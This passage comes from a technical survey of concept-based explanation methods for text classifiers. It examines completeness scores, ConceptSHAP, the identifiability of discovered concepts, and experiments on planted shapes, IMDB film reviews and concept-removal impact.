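Perfect reconstruction makes all three errors zero, but concepts can be fully complete even when the reconstruction is poor, provided that the head's output does not depend on what the reconstruction has lost. The theorem covers the method of Yeh and colleagues, with the recovery network as the decoder, but the bound is probably of little use there. Training optimizes the recovery network only so that the head predicts the right label, not so that it reconstructs Φ(x) accurately, so RE may be large even when FE is small.

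Unlike the completeness score, FE and MCE compare the reconstruction with the classifier's own outputs, including its mistakes and its confidence. FE needs no labels, so it can be calculated on any collection of texts.

### When concept contributions add up to a prediction

Users often want an explanation in the form of a sum, with points added for praise and subtracted for insults. Kůr and colleagues examine three rules for calculating a concept's contribution to one class score. Insertion starts with every concept score at zero and adds only that concept's score. Occlusion starts with all the scores and sets that concept's score to zero. Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's score by the rate at which the output changes with it.

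All three rules give the same contributions if the decoder and head together are affine, meaning they compute a constant plus a weighted sum. Suppose the output is 0.5 + 2v₁ − 3v₂, and a review has scores v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.4. The contributions are 2 and −1.2, and adding them to the constant gives the output, 1.3.

If the output is instead the product v₁v₂ and both scores are 1, the output is 1. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because adding either one alone leaves the output at 0. Occlusion and gradient-times-input each give both concepts 1, for a total of 2. None of these rules gives contributions that sum to the output, and they give different results for whether the concepts matter.

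Kůr and colleagues prove that the discrepancy, also measured as a root mean square, is at most

M · √(mean of ‖C(x)‖⁴),

where M limits how quickly the slope of the decoder and head can change. In the product example, M is 1 and the bound is 2, while the actual discrepancy is 1.

Even when there is no discrepancy of this kind, the contributions add up to the reconstructed output, h(D(C(x))), rather than the classifier's own output. The total error is therefore at most FE plus the discrepancy. The exact result does not extend to probabilities, because converting class scores into probabilities is not an affine step. It also does not extend to the recovery network of Yeh and colleagues, which has a nonlinear hidden layer. ConceptSHAP shares add up in theory, but they divide a single score for a whole dataset and do not explain the classification of a particular review.

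### How tight the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each, and repeated every test three times on samples of 25,000 images. They split the network at two points after which it is affine, so they could calculate L exactly.

FE was between 25% and 27% of L · RE at the split just before the final layer, but only 9% to 11% at the earlier split. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions the head is not very sensitive to. At the earlier split, the head also averages over 49 image positions, so errors at different positions partly cancelled.

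MCE can't be calculated exactly because it involves every possible function. Kůr and colleagues instead trained alternative heads on the concept scores, which reduced the error by at most about 9%. For this network, such a small improvement gives some support to Yeh and colleagues' decision to keep the original head, but it doesn't rule out a better alternative.

Contributions added up almost exactly for the four methods with affine decoders. For the one nonlinear decoder, they missed the reconstructed output by at most 4.5, but the bound on the total error was between about 1,700 and 2,700. Among the rules, gradient-times-input was never off by more than 0.25, while insertion and occlusion became less accurate as the number of concepts grew.

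The theorem explains why training for good reconstruction tends to help completeness, but it is a poor way to estimate the error in practice. Anyone who can calculate RE can also measure FE directly by running the head on the rebuilt representations. For a deeper head, estimating L would usually mean multiplying the limits for each layer, which would make the bound even looser. The tests also did not include any text classifiers.

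### Similar accuracy, different decisions

Several limitations of the completeness score follow from its definition by arithmetic or simple algebra. They show what a high score does not guarantee, but only experiments can show whether a particular classifier is affected.

The completeness score does not measure how often the reconstruction agrees with the classifier. The film-review classifier is wrong on 10% of reviews, and the reconstruction from its four concepts is wrong on about 11.2%. If the reconstruction makes all the classifier's mistakes and some of its own, the two disagree on 1.2% of reviews. If they never make a mistake on the same review, they disagree on 10% + 11.2% = 21.2%. On 12,500 test reviews, a score of 0.97 is therefore compatible with anything from 150 to 2,650 disagreements.

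Even a perfect completeness score would not guarantee that the predictions rebuilt from concepts match the classifier's own, because two sets of predictions that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of reviews. Recovery accuracy, the share of texts on which the two predictions match, would measure this directly, but Yeh and colleagues do not report it. For the film reviews, it could be anywhere from 78.8% to 98.8%. The true figure is probably nearer the upper end, since a review that is hard to classify from its full representation is likely to be hard to classify from its concepts too.

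Comparing with labels also rewards concepts for being correct where the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier regularly takes sarcastic praise at face value. Concepts that reproduce this mistake score lower than concepts that lead to the correct label, although only the former would reveal the mistake to a user. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, therefore replace the true labels with the model's own predictions when they analyse the score. In their example, one can learn how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions without knowing who eventually repaid.

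### The classifier's own decision as a concept

An explanation could still be empty if the labels were replaced. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a linear head with no constant term and treats each text as one snippet. It calls a review positive when the inner product of Φ(x) with a weight vector w is above zero. If the only concept vector points along w and the threshold β is zero, the concept score just repeats the classifier's decision, with 1 for every review it calls positive and 0 for every other review. A recovery network can turn 1 into w and 0 into −w, and the head then reproduces every decision.

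The completeness of this concept is exactly 1, its recovery accuracy is 100%, and its ConceptSHAP share is the whole score. But the explanation is circular, because the concept is just whatever makes the classifier call a review positive. The snippets nearest to w will be the ones the classifier scores as most positive, and these may well be full of words like "excellent". The concept may therefore look perfectly readable, but a user would learn only that the classifier responds to sentiment.

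The same thing can happen with more classes. For a linear head with K classes, the K weight vectors reproduce all the class scores if we leave out the thresholding and rescaling. A high completeness score from K or more concepts is then unremarkable. Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, but that classifier's head was not a single linear layer, and several of the concepts, such as grass, were important for more than one animal. For the film reviews, two concepts were mostly negative and two mostly positive, so they are harder to distinguish from parts of the classifier's own decision.

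### Completeness as association

Feng and colleagues approach concept measures by asking what properties a measure should have. They start from a model that answers 1 or −1, written h(x) in their notation, and a concept c(x) that ranges from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). They propose three axioms:

- Linearity: the measure is a sum of separate terms, one for each example.
- Recursivity: splitting an example into two with the same prediction and concept value, and dividing its probability between them, changes nothing.
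- Similarity: an example adds more to the measure when its concept value and prediction are close.

The first two axioms imply that the measure is an average of some function of c(x) and h(x) over the examples. The third axiom still allows more than one function, and Feng and colleagues consider three measures. One is the average of the product c(x)h(x). Another is the average concept value among examples that the model puts in the class, which they call a measure of the concept's necessity. The last is the average prediction among examples that contain the concept, which they call sufficiency.

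They then prove that completeness belongs with sufficiency. For one concept that is simply present or absent, and with the model's predictions in place of labels, the best achievable accuracy is

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |mean of h(x) when c(x) = ℓ| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where ℓ is 1 or −1. Suppose 40% of reviews contain the concept and the classifier calls 90% of these negative, while it calls 70% of the others positive. The best rule is to guess negative when the concept is present and positive when it is absent. It is right in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78% of cases, and the formula gives the same result.

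For a single binary concept, completeness measures only association. The formula depends only on how often the concept and each prediction occur together, not on how the classifier works. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one can calculate the measure for any model without training a recovery network. But it also means that a concept the classifier uses and one that merely occurs alongside it get the same score if their frequencies match. The theorem covers only this case, and concept vectors at least have to come from the classifier's representation.

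The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" need the same caution. If every positive review contains the word "the", the word is fully necessary by this measure, although deleting it would rarely change the classifier's prediction. Feng and colleagues link TCAV to necessity, but under a very narrow condition. The link holds to within 0.1 only if every example in the class lies within about three degrees of the head's weight vector.

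### Different concepts with the same score

Without the threshold, a set of concepts and any invertible remixing of it have the same completeness score, because the recovery network can undo the remixing first. Suppose one concept stands for complaints about wasted time and another for insults to the acting, with scores a and b. One could replace these scores with (a + b)/√2, which measures complaints in general, and (a − b)/√2, which measures whether they concern time more than acting. A recovery network can calculate the old scores from the new ones, so the best achievable accuracy is the same for both pairs, and so is the completeness score.

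The threshold breaks this tie in some cases. With β = 0.3, two snippets that originally score (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) keep those scores and remain distinct. After the remixing, they score about (0.99, −0.14) and (0.99, 0.14). The second number is below the threshold for both, so both become (1, 0) and can no longer be told apart. But neither the threshold nor the pull towards nearby snippets comes with a proof that only one set of concepts can score best, or that the best-scoring set matches what the head uses.

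Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when such a proof is possible. They assume that underlying components generated the data and that the representation mixes them linearly. A discovery method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to return each one separately, though their order and scale may differ. They regard this as a minimum requirement, because there is little reason to trust a method with unknown components if it cannot recover known ones. They note that ACE and the method of Yeh and colleagues, which they call ConceptSHAP, have no such formal guarantee.

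Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, set out which assumptions remove which ambiguities. Ravikumar is also one of the authors of the completeness method. Their results, which restate classical theorems in a common form, include these:

| Assumptions about the concepts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The representation is an invertible linear mixture of them | Any invertible remixing |
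| They are also statistically independent, with equal variance | Rotations |
| In addition, at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution | Only trivial changes, such as their order |
| At most s are active at once, and any 2s of their directions are linearly independent | Order and scale |

When a cloud of points has independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, it looks the same from every angle, so nothing in the data favours any one set of axes. For text, independence is perhaps a harder condition to meet than non-Gaussianity, since reviewers who complain about the script often complain about the acting too.

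Leemann and colleagues propose two criteria that allow for dependent concepts. One requires each component to affect different pixels of an image. The other requires only that the components' effects are at right angles, but it also needs the relative strength of these effects to vary between images. Without this variation, a method cannot choose between dividing the sky into left and right or into upper and lower. On artificial images that met a criterion's conditions, that criterion recovered the components perfectly. On a standard set of computer-drawn scenes with correlated properties, the different-pixels criterion gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its scores were only between 0.51 and 0.75, where 1 means a perfect one-to-one match. It is unclear how to apply this criterion to text, because a single word can express a topic and an opinion at once.

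A different approach relies on the labels. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that concepts are identifiable without assumptions about their form if the classes are diverse enough. According to the paper, earlier work, including *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), identified the space of concepts up to a linear transformation. Film reviews with only two classes seem unlikely to meet the 2025 paper's diversity condition.

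Researchers have studied the problem most closely for sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild representations from a large dictionary of directions with few active at once. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that several sparse solutions can reach similar values of the training objective, so accurate and sparse reconstruction is not enough to identify a concept. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) go further in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proving that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every concept can be replaced by another that has the same dictionary and reconstruction accuracy but activates different concepts on some inputs. Two explanations could therefore use the same set of concepts but differ in which ones they attribute to a text.

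Nelson and colleagues also measured how far repeated training runs agreed on Pythia-160M, a small language model. With the standard type of sparse autoencoder, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the concepts active in either run on a given input were active in both. One of their modified versions had the lowest reconstruction error, yet its agreement was slightly worse, at 0.80 and 38%. Another version had a higher error than the standard type but reached 0.87 and 63%. Better reconstruction gives a better guarantee of completeness under the theorem of Kůr and colleagues, but these results show that it need not make the concepts more reproducible.

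Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a "bare minimum", because if two runs produce different mechanisms, at most one can be the true one. Yeh and colleagues report no comparison between runs for their film-review concepts, although it would need only a second training run with a different random start.

### Duplicate concepts

ConceptSHAP splits credit equally between two identical concepts, yet removing either one leaves completeness unchanged because the recovery network can use the other. A user who looked only at the effect of removal would conclude that neither concept mattered, even though both would have moderate importance scores.

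Duplicate concepts can reverse a ranking. Suppose concept A adds 0.6 to completeness and concept B adds 0.3, regardless of the order in which they are added. Their shares are then 0.6 and 0.3. If the set contains three copies of A, each copy gets 0.2 and B still gets 0.3, so B ranks above every copy of A even though the classifier has not changed.

Yeh and colleagues deleted near-copies of the animal concepts before calculating shares, which avoids the worst cases. But two vectors with an inner product of 0.9, just below their cut-off, can still carry much of the same information. Even concepts whose vectors are at right angles can overlap in information if the things they stand for usually occur together. It would be safer to report the share of a group of related concepts along with the shares of its members.

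### Dependence on the test data

The completeness score is an average over a particular collection of texts, so it can change when the texts do. The invented classifier from earlier relies entirely on ratings such as "2 out of 10". In this example, the ratings always match the true labels, and half of the reviews are positive. In one collection, the tone of the review matches the rating 97% of the time, so a concept for scornful language leads to the right label in 97% of cases. Its completeness is (0.97 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.94. On another website, where polite reviewers often give low ratings, tone and rating match only 60% of the time, and the same concept has a completeness of 0.2 for the same classifier.

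Kůr and colleagues define errors that depend on the data in the same way, and state that guarantees obtained from a particular dataset hold only for that dataset. Their proof also applies to individual texts, because its limit on magnification holds for each input separately. If the head's Lipschitz constant is known, the reconstruction error on a new text limits how far the rebuilt output can be from the classifier's output on that text.

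The simplest precaution before relying on a set of concepts beyond the original test data is to recalculate recovery accuracy on the new texts, which requires no labels. The most informative texts are those in which features that usually occur together do not, such as a scornful review with a high rating. A random sample of ordinary reviews contains few of these, so even a large test set may hardly affect the score of a concept that the classifier does not use.

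## Tests by the method's authors: planted concepts and film reviews

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a discovery method should find in an ordinary classifier. In experiments published in 2019 and 2020, Yeh and colleagues therefore first tested their method on an artificial task for which they had chosen the correct concepts themselves. They then applied it to animal photographs and film reviews, where they could check the concepts only indirectly.

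### Images with planted shapes

Each artificial image contains up to 15 different shapes, in random colours and at random, non-overlapping positions. Each shape has an independent 50% chance of appearing. Every image also has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on which of the first five shapes are present. The other ten shapes and all the colours are distractions. One label is yes whenever shape 3 is present. Another is yes when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present, and another when both shapes 2 and 3 or both shapes 4 and 5 are present.

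Yeh and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on 48,000 of these images, and it got 99.9% of the labels right on 12,000 others. A network this accurate must be using the five relevant shapes, so a good method should return one concept for each.

They compared their method with PCA, k-means clustering and two forms of ACE, one using its usual image segments and one using square patches. Each method had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students who knew some machine learning looked at the ten image patches nearest each concept and picked the most common shape from a list of all 15. Each student judged two randomly chosen methods, so eight students judged each method.

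| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not measured |

All eight students who judged the new method's concepts named all five shapes that determine the labels. Students mostly agreed about which shapes ACE's concepts showed, but those included only about three of the five, partly because ACE returned the same shape more than once. ACE's concepts were therefore nearly as readable as the new method's, but they left out part of what the network needed. One PCA concept showed two shapes together in all ten examples, and one k-means concept showed a shape that has no effect on the labels.

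The alignment score does not depend on human judges. A shape is counted as present if any patch of the image has an inner product with a concept vector above some cut-off. The score is the average accuracy of this rule over the five relevant shapes, using the best vector for each. Each shape appears in half the images, so a useless vector would score about 0.5, and ACE's 0.741 is roughly halfway between that and a perfect score.

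The task was particularly hard for ACE because Yeh and colleagues selected from its candidate concepts by TCAV score, which measures how consistently a concept affects the answer in one direction. Five of the 15 labels involve exclusive-or. For such a label, adding shape 2 changes the answer from no to yes if shape 3 is absent, but from yes to no if shape 3 is present, so the effect has no consistent direction. In the 2019 version, Yeh and colleagues suggest that this may be the main reason for ACE's poor results, and say that they tried many other ways of selecting its concepts without success. This is a weakness of ranking by TCAV, but a task with fewer exclusive-or labels would probably have shown a smaller gap.

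### How far success with planted concepts carries over

Failure on a test like this would be more informative than success, because finding known concepts is only a minimum requirement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their own planted-feature test a "lower-bound test" for the same reason. They built it for sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, just as every golden retriever is a dog. They argue that the artificial experiments common in their field are too small and unrealistic to compare methods properly.

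None of the autoencoders Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried performed perfectly on this larger test. One type, which selects directions one after another, improved its reconstruction of the representations without learning the planted directions. On the shape images, by contrast, completeness and alignment went together. An earlier version of the paper by Yeh and colleagues compares methods that return between 5 and 10 concepts, and their method scored highest on both measures throughout. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that this agreement may not hold when there are many overlapping features.

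The coin tosses also make the shapes statistically independent, unlike the topics of a film review. Leemann and colleagues measured the effect of correlation using a small network that classified computer-drawn scenes. Independent component analysis, a classical method that looks for independent directions, scored 0.65 out of 1 for recovering the scenes' true properties when these were uncorrelated, but only about 0.31 when the colours of the floor and the background tended to go together. This shows that good results with independent concepts are weak evidence about correlated ones, although the comparison did not include the method of Yeh and colleagues and so does not show that it would fail in the same way.

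The two tests also differ in how much can be inferred from the labels, which may matter more. Using the formulas that Yeh and colleagues publish for the 15 labels, one can always work out from an image's labels whether each of shapes 2, 3, 4 and 5 is present, and in seven out of eight images one can also work out whether shape 1 is. A set of concepts that predicts all the labels must therefore capture nearly all the relevant shapes, and the training objective rewards it for doing so. A film review has only one yes-or-no label, and a single direction for general approval could predict most of these labels, so the objective rewards the method much less for separating bad acting from a bad script.

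The comparison also gave every method the correct number of concepts, which users of a real classifier would not know. A cross is either absent from an image or present in one definite place, whereas ten words of a review can mock the script and praise the cast at once. The shape test shows that the method can find the right concepts under favourable conditions and that it did so better than its rivals, but it provides little evidence about how well the method works on text.

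### Photographs of animals

In the second experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained Inception-V3, a large image classifier, to recognise 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They used 26,905 photographs for training and 2,965 for evaluation. No list of correct concepts exists for this classifier, so they compared methods by completeness, and their own method scored highest.

They also trained a version of the method without the log-likelihood term, and its completeness was much lower. This confirms that the term raises completeness, but the result was expected, because completeness is based on label accuracy and no other term targets label accuracy. The same ablation on the shape images is better evidence that the term is useful, because Yeh and colleagues found that it also helped the method retrieve the planted shapes, especially when the method could return only a few concepts.

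A reviewer asked for a study with human judges on real images, and the authors added one in their reply. Ten people saw the top four images for a concept and chose which of three other image patches belonged with them. The two wrong options were random patches from the same kind of animal. The study used three concepts from each method, one each for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The judges chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for PCA, while guessing would give 33.3%.

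Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, of which 22 were correct for the method, 18 for k-means and 8 for PCA. The four-answer lead over k-means could easily be due to chance, particularly since a different draw of three concepts might have been easier or harder to recognise. The lead over PCA is probably too large to be due to chance. The study therefore suggests only that the method achieved higher completeness than k-means without an obvious loss of readability.

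The same reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues had called its empirical validation "somewhat problematic" and wondered how the experiments were chosen, because earlier work on concept vectors had used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Yeh and colleagues answered that they could not show results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The reviewer then marked the concern about how widely the method works as only partially addressed.

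### Four concepts for film reviews

In the text experiment, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts for the IMDB classifier, a four-layer convolutional network. Together, the concepts had a completeness of 0.97.

| Concept | One of the nearest snippets | Some frequent words in the nearest 500 snippets | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "poorly constructed what comes across as interesting is the" | worst (168), ever (69), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 |
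| 2 | "i feel like i was ripped off and hollywood" | not (58), too (23), even (19), 2 (16), never (14) | 0.306 |
| 3 | "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate" | movies (19), like (18), love (15), good (12), character (11) | 0.174 |
| 4 | "father and my adult son peter falk is excellent" | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19), hilarious (15) | 0.141 |

Yeh and colleagues describe concept 1 as direct criticism of the film and concept 4 as very positive adjectives, and the word counts support both descriptions. "Worst" occurs 168 times in the 500 snippets nearest to concept 1, and "excellent" occurs 50 times in those nearest to concept 4. Some snippets are hard to read, though. In one of those nearest to concept 4, four of the nine printed positions hold placeholders for words outside the network's vocabulary.

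Concept 2 is more mixed. Yeh and colleagues say that it contains negativity expressed through words such as "not" and "doesn't". It also often contains the numbers 1 and 2, which they interpret as very low ratings, as in "normally it would earn at least 2 or 3". Other snippets are grudging praise, such as "but this thing is watchable if only for bela". All of these raise the same concept score, so a user cannot tell from the explanation which of them the classifier depends on. A classifier that depends heavily on ratings typed into the text will do worse on a website where reviewers don't type them, but one that depends on negation or a grudging tone may do fine.

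Concept 3 is the hardest to name. No word occurs more than 19 times in its 500 snippets. The suggestion that it concerns the plot fits the snippet "male because marie has a crush on her attractive", but not "i am beginning to see what she has been", which could come from almost any kind of text. Yeh and colleagues did not test any of their four descriptions on readers.

The ConceptSHAP scores add up to 0.901, but the efficiency condition requires 0.97. This unexplained gap of 0.069 affects what one can conclude from the ranking, because it is more than twice the difference between concept 2 and the lower-scoring concept 1 (0.026) or between concept 3 and the lower-scoring concept 4 (0.033).

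Yeh and colleagues suggest that negative concept 2 may contribute more than negative concept 1 because it detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. This is plausible and fits the positive concepts, where the vaguer concept 3 has a larger share than the emphatic concept 4. Calculating the shares separately for reviews the classifier is unsure about could test the idea, but they do not report doing so. It is safer to rely on the larger difference between the two negative concepts, whose shares total 0.586, and the two positive ones, whose shares total 0.315.

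Yeh and colleagues also report the completeness of PCA, k-means and random directions for images but not for the film reviews. The recovery network is flexible and receives hundreds of scores for a review of ordinary length, so four random directions might preserve much of the review's sentiment. Without a score for random directions, we cannot tell how much of the 0.97 is due to the choice of concepts. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, make a related objection, that the two-layer recovery network obscures how the concepts relate to the classifier's output. A later version of their paper, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), proposes checking that an explanation made of random concepts scores as less faithful than a real one. It reports that earlier ways of mapping concepts to outputs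 fail this check. These tests used image classifiers, so the result may not hold for film reviews.

An older experiment on the same reviews better illustrates that concepts can have high completeness without being easy to interpret. The five concepts that Yeh and colleagues found for the BERT classifier in the October 2019 version of their paper had a completeness of 0.995, as they defined it then. The snippets for each concept mostly share a single word: "characters" for one concept, "think" for two, "watch" for another and "after" for the last. The snippets for "after" include "soon after watching this film you will realize why it" and "right after this little girl killed the first person very". The shared word is obvious, but it is hard to see why "after" should help anyone decide whether a review is favourable.

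Yeh and colleagues note that the snippets for "watch" generally encourage the reader to see the film, and think this is probably why that concept had the largest ConceptSHAP score. They offer no similar explanation for "after" or "think". BERT's representation of a word also reflects the words around it, so these concept directions may carry sentiment from the context that a reader couldn't infer from the shared word alone. If so, a user who named each concept after its shared word would misunderstand what the classifier was using, even though the set of concepts was almost complete.

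### Adding snippets to reviews

Yeh and colleagues changed the classifier's input text in only one of the film-review tests, the last. For each concept, they drew five snippets at random from the 500 nearest to it, added them to the end of every test review, and recorded the mean prediction, where higher values are more positive. The mean prediction for the original reviews was 0.516.

A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues pointed out that adding any odd text might disturb the classifier, and proposed adding five random words as a control. The authors added five random snippets instead, which brought the mean to 0.498.

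| Snippets added | Mean prediction | Difference from random snippets | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.498 | | |
| Concept 1 | 0.103 | −0.395 | 0.280 |
| Concept 2 | 0.364 | −0.134 | 0.306 |
| Concept 3 | 0.594 | +0.096 | 0.174 |
| Concept 4 | 0.678 | +0.180 | 0.141 |

The control rules out the reviewer's alternative explanation. Random additions lowered the mean by only 0.018, so the much larger changes must come from the snippets' content. All four changes are also in the direction that Yeh and colleagues had inferred from reading the snippets. This agreement is most useful for concept 3, whose snippets are so vague that a reader could easily doubt it was positive.

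Five snippets from concept 1 produced about 79% of the largest possible fall from the control, while five from concept 4 produced only about 36% of the largest possible rise. In an earlier version of the paper, Yeh and colleagues report that more than 90% of the test reviews became negative after the concept 1 snippets were added. About fifty scornful words at the end were therefore enough to make the classifier label most favourable reviews negative, while fifty enthusiastic words had much less effect on unfavourable ones. A user might want to know this before relying on the classifier's predictions for reviews that end with a complaint.

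Yeh and colleagues conclude that the concept score is highly related to how the model makes its predictions. The test supports only the weaker claim that the snippets influence the classifier. Snippets near concept 1 differ from random ones in more than their position along the concept vector. For example, they are more likely to contain "worst" or "awful", and those words should affect any film-review classifier with 90% accuracy. Almost any strongly worded text would have changed the predictions, whether or not the method had found a direction that the prediction head uses.

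The results also do not confirm the ConceptSHAP ranking. Concept 4 has the smallest share but the second-largest effect, and concept 2 has the largest share but only the third-largest effect. The rankings can differ because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to label reviews as people wrote them, while the test measures the effect of adding a large amount of the concept. A rare but emphatic phrase can have a large effect when someone adds it to every review, yet help to label few unaltered ones. The test therefore cannot be used to check the importance scores.

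A stricter control would have used equally scornful snippets chosen without the concept vectors, for example by searching for words from a standard list of negative terms. If these had also lowered the mean to about 0.1, the test would show only that the classifier responds to scorn. If the concept 1 snippets had lowered it much further, that would be some evidence that the vector captures something particular to this classifier. Even then, the snippets would change many parts of the representation at once, so the effect could come from something other than the component along the concept vector.

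## Removing concepts from the representation

Researchers can also remove one concept from the representation and record whether the prediction changes. This test is more selective than adding snippets, and it leaves the review unchanged. The main studies that do this for text classifiers use transformers, in which concepts are harder to connect to particular words than in Yeh and colleagues' film-review network.

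### Concepts in a transformer

The convolutional film-review network computes a snippet's vector from that snippet's ten words. A transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most other current language models, has a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and updates it at each layer using the vectors of other tokens. In BERT, a token's vector can depend on any other token, so the vector for "film" may reflect a negative remark three sentences later.

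In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted the token vectors of several text classifiers into groups of similar vectors. When the word "entertainment" appeared in a negative film review, it fell into a group with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, and when it appeared in a positive review, it fell into a group with 97% from positive ones. A word's vector can therefore be close to a concept vector because of the surrounding text.

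BERT places a special marker at the start of each text. For classification, its prediction head usually takes only the vector at that marker as input, using it as a summary of the text. Searching this vector for concepts treats the whole text as a single snippet, so the examples nearest to a concept are entire reviews, averaging 234 words on IMDB, instead of ten-word phrases.

Identifying the words a concept responds to requires a second explanation method. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, combine gradients with relevance scores passed back through the layers to give every token a score for each concept. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use another gradient-based method and warn that such methods are noisy and often spread importance over many words.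 If the highlighted words make no sense, either the concept is poor or the explanation method has failed. Even when the words make sense, the method may have picked out a plausible word that the concept does not depend on.

### The case for measuring impact

Zhao and colleagues argue that features which recover a classifier's predictions may only be correlated with them. They give the analogy of hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and exposure to ultraviolet light, so that ice cream sales predict sunburn without causing it. Similarly, a text produces some features that the classifier uses and others that only occur alongside them. The representation contains both kinds, so a method that selects features only by how well they recover predictions may return either.

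AI Singapore's *HI-Concept*, a summary of a later version of the study, illustrates this with the phrase "hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs next to "mess", a weather concept could help recover negative predictions. But if the classifier responds only to "mess", removing that concept would not change its predictions.

Zhao and colleagues define the impact of a concept as the change in the prediction when the concept is absent. They estimate it by setting the concept's score to zero and running the recovery network g and the prediction head h again:

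I(c_i) = mean over test texts of |h(g(v(x))) − h(g(v₋ᵢ(x)))|,

where v₋ᵢ(x) stands for the concept scores with the i-th concept set to zero. If removing a concept lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.90 to 0.65 for one text and leaves it at 0.80 for another, its impact on these two texts is 0.125. They also report how far recovery accuracy changes when one concept is missing. Both figures are averages over all the concepts in a set.

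Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the threshold, the recovery network and the two readability terms of Yeh and colleagues. It compares the rebuilt prediction with the classifier's own probabilities instead of the true labels, which removes one of the objections to the completeness score. It then adds two losses, which training makes as small as possible. The auto-encoding loss is the squared error of the rebuilt representation,

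L_enc = (1/d) ‖Φ(x) − g(v(x))‖²,

where d is the length of the representation. According to AI Singapore, its purpose is to keep the representation meaningful after the removal of a concept. The causality loss is the negative of the change that removal causes,

L_cau = −Σ_{i∈S} Σ_x |h(g(v(x))) − h(g(v₋ᵢ(x)))|,

where S is a randomly chosen set of concepts. A removal that shifts a probability by 0.3 contributes −0.3, so training favours concepts whose removal has a large effect.

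Zhao and colleagues found that training for accurate recovery and high impact together from the start usually led to low accuracy. They therefore train for 100 passes through the data and add the causality loss only halfway through. From that point, they hold the recovery network fixed and adjust only the concept vectors. They exempt one concept from the causality loss so that it can carry context the reconstruction needs. Finally, they discard any concepts whose impact is close to zero. This helps a user who asked for too many concepts, but it also raises the average impact of the rest, and they do not say whether they applied the same filter to the competing methods' concepts.

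### Results on film reviews and news

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on IMDB and on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They explained three classifiers: a small six-layer transformer trained from scratch, BERT, and T5, a language model that generates its answer as text. Each explanation had ten concepts from a layer near the output.

| Dataset and classifier | Recovery accuracy: completeness-aware method | Recovery accuracy: HI-Concept | Change in accuracy on removal: completeness-aware method | Change in accuracy on removal: HI-Concept |
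|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.36% | 88.78% | 1.30 | 11.06 |
| IMDB, BERT | 95.84% | 94.53% | 0.06 | 9.47 |
| IMDB, T5 | 60.20% | 99.50% | 20.21 | 38.34 |
| AG News, small transformer | 73.01% | 99.50% | 0.00 | 7.12 |
| AG News, BERT | 93.46% | 99.90% | 4.44 | 10.54 |
| AG News, T5 | 0.00% | 99.46% | 0.00 | 52.20 |

BERT on IMDB is the most informative case because both the completeness-aware method and HI-Concept recovered the predictions well. With the completeness-aware method, the rebuilt prediction matched BERT's own on 95.84% of reviews, but removing a concept changed this recovery accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on average. HI-Concept recovered slightly fewer predictions, but removing one of its concepts changed recovery accuracy by 9.47 points. PCA recovered 96.68% with an average change of 0.02 points, and k-means recovered 98.69% with a change of 1.56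 points. Recovery accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing a concept.

The contrast is smaller in terms of probabilities. Average impact was 0.050 for the completeness-aware concepts and 0.104 for HI-Concept, a factor of about two, whereas the accuracy changes differ by a factor of more than 150. Part of the reason may be that the accuracy change is a net figure. If removing a concept makes some rebuilt predictions wrong and an equal number right, recovery accuracy stays the same. Recovery accuracy started at 95.84%, so removing a concept could flip about 8% of the predictions without changing it.

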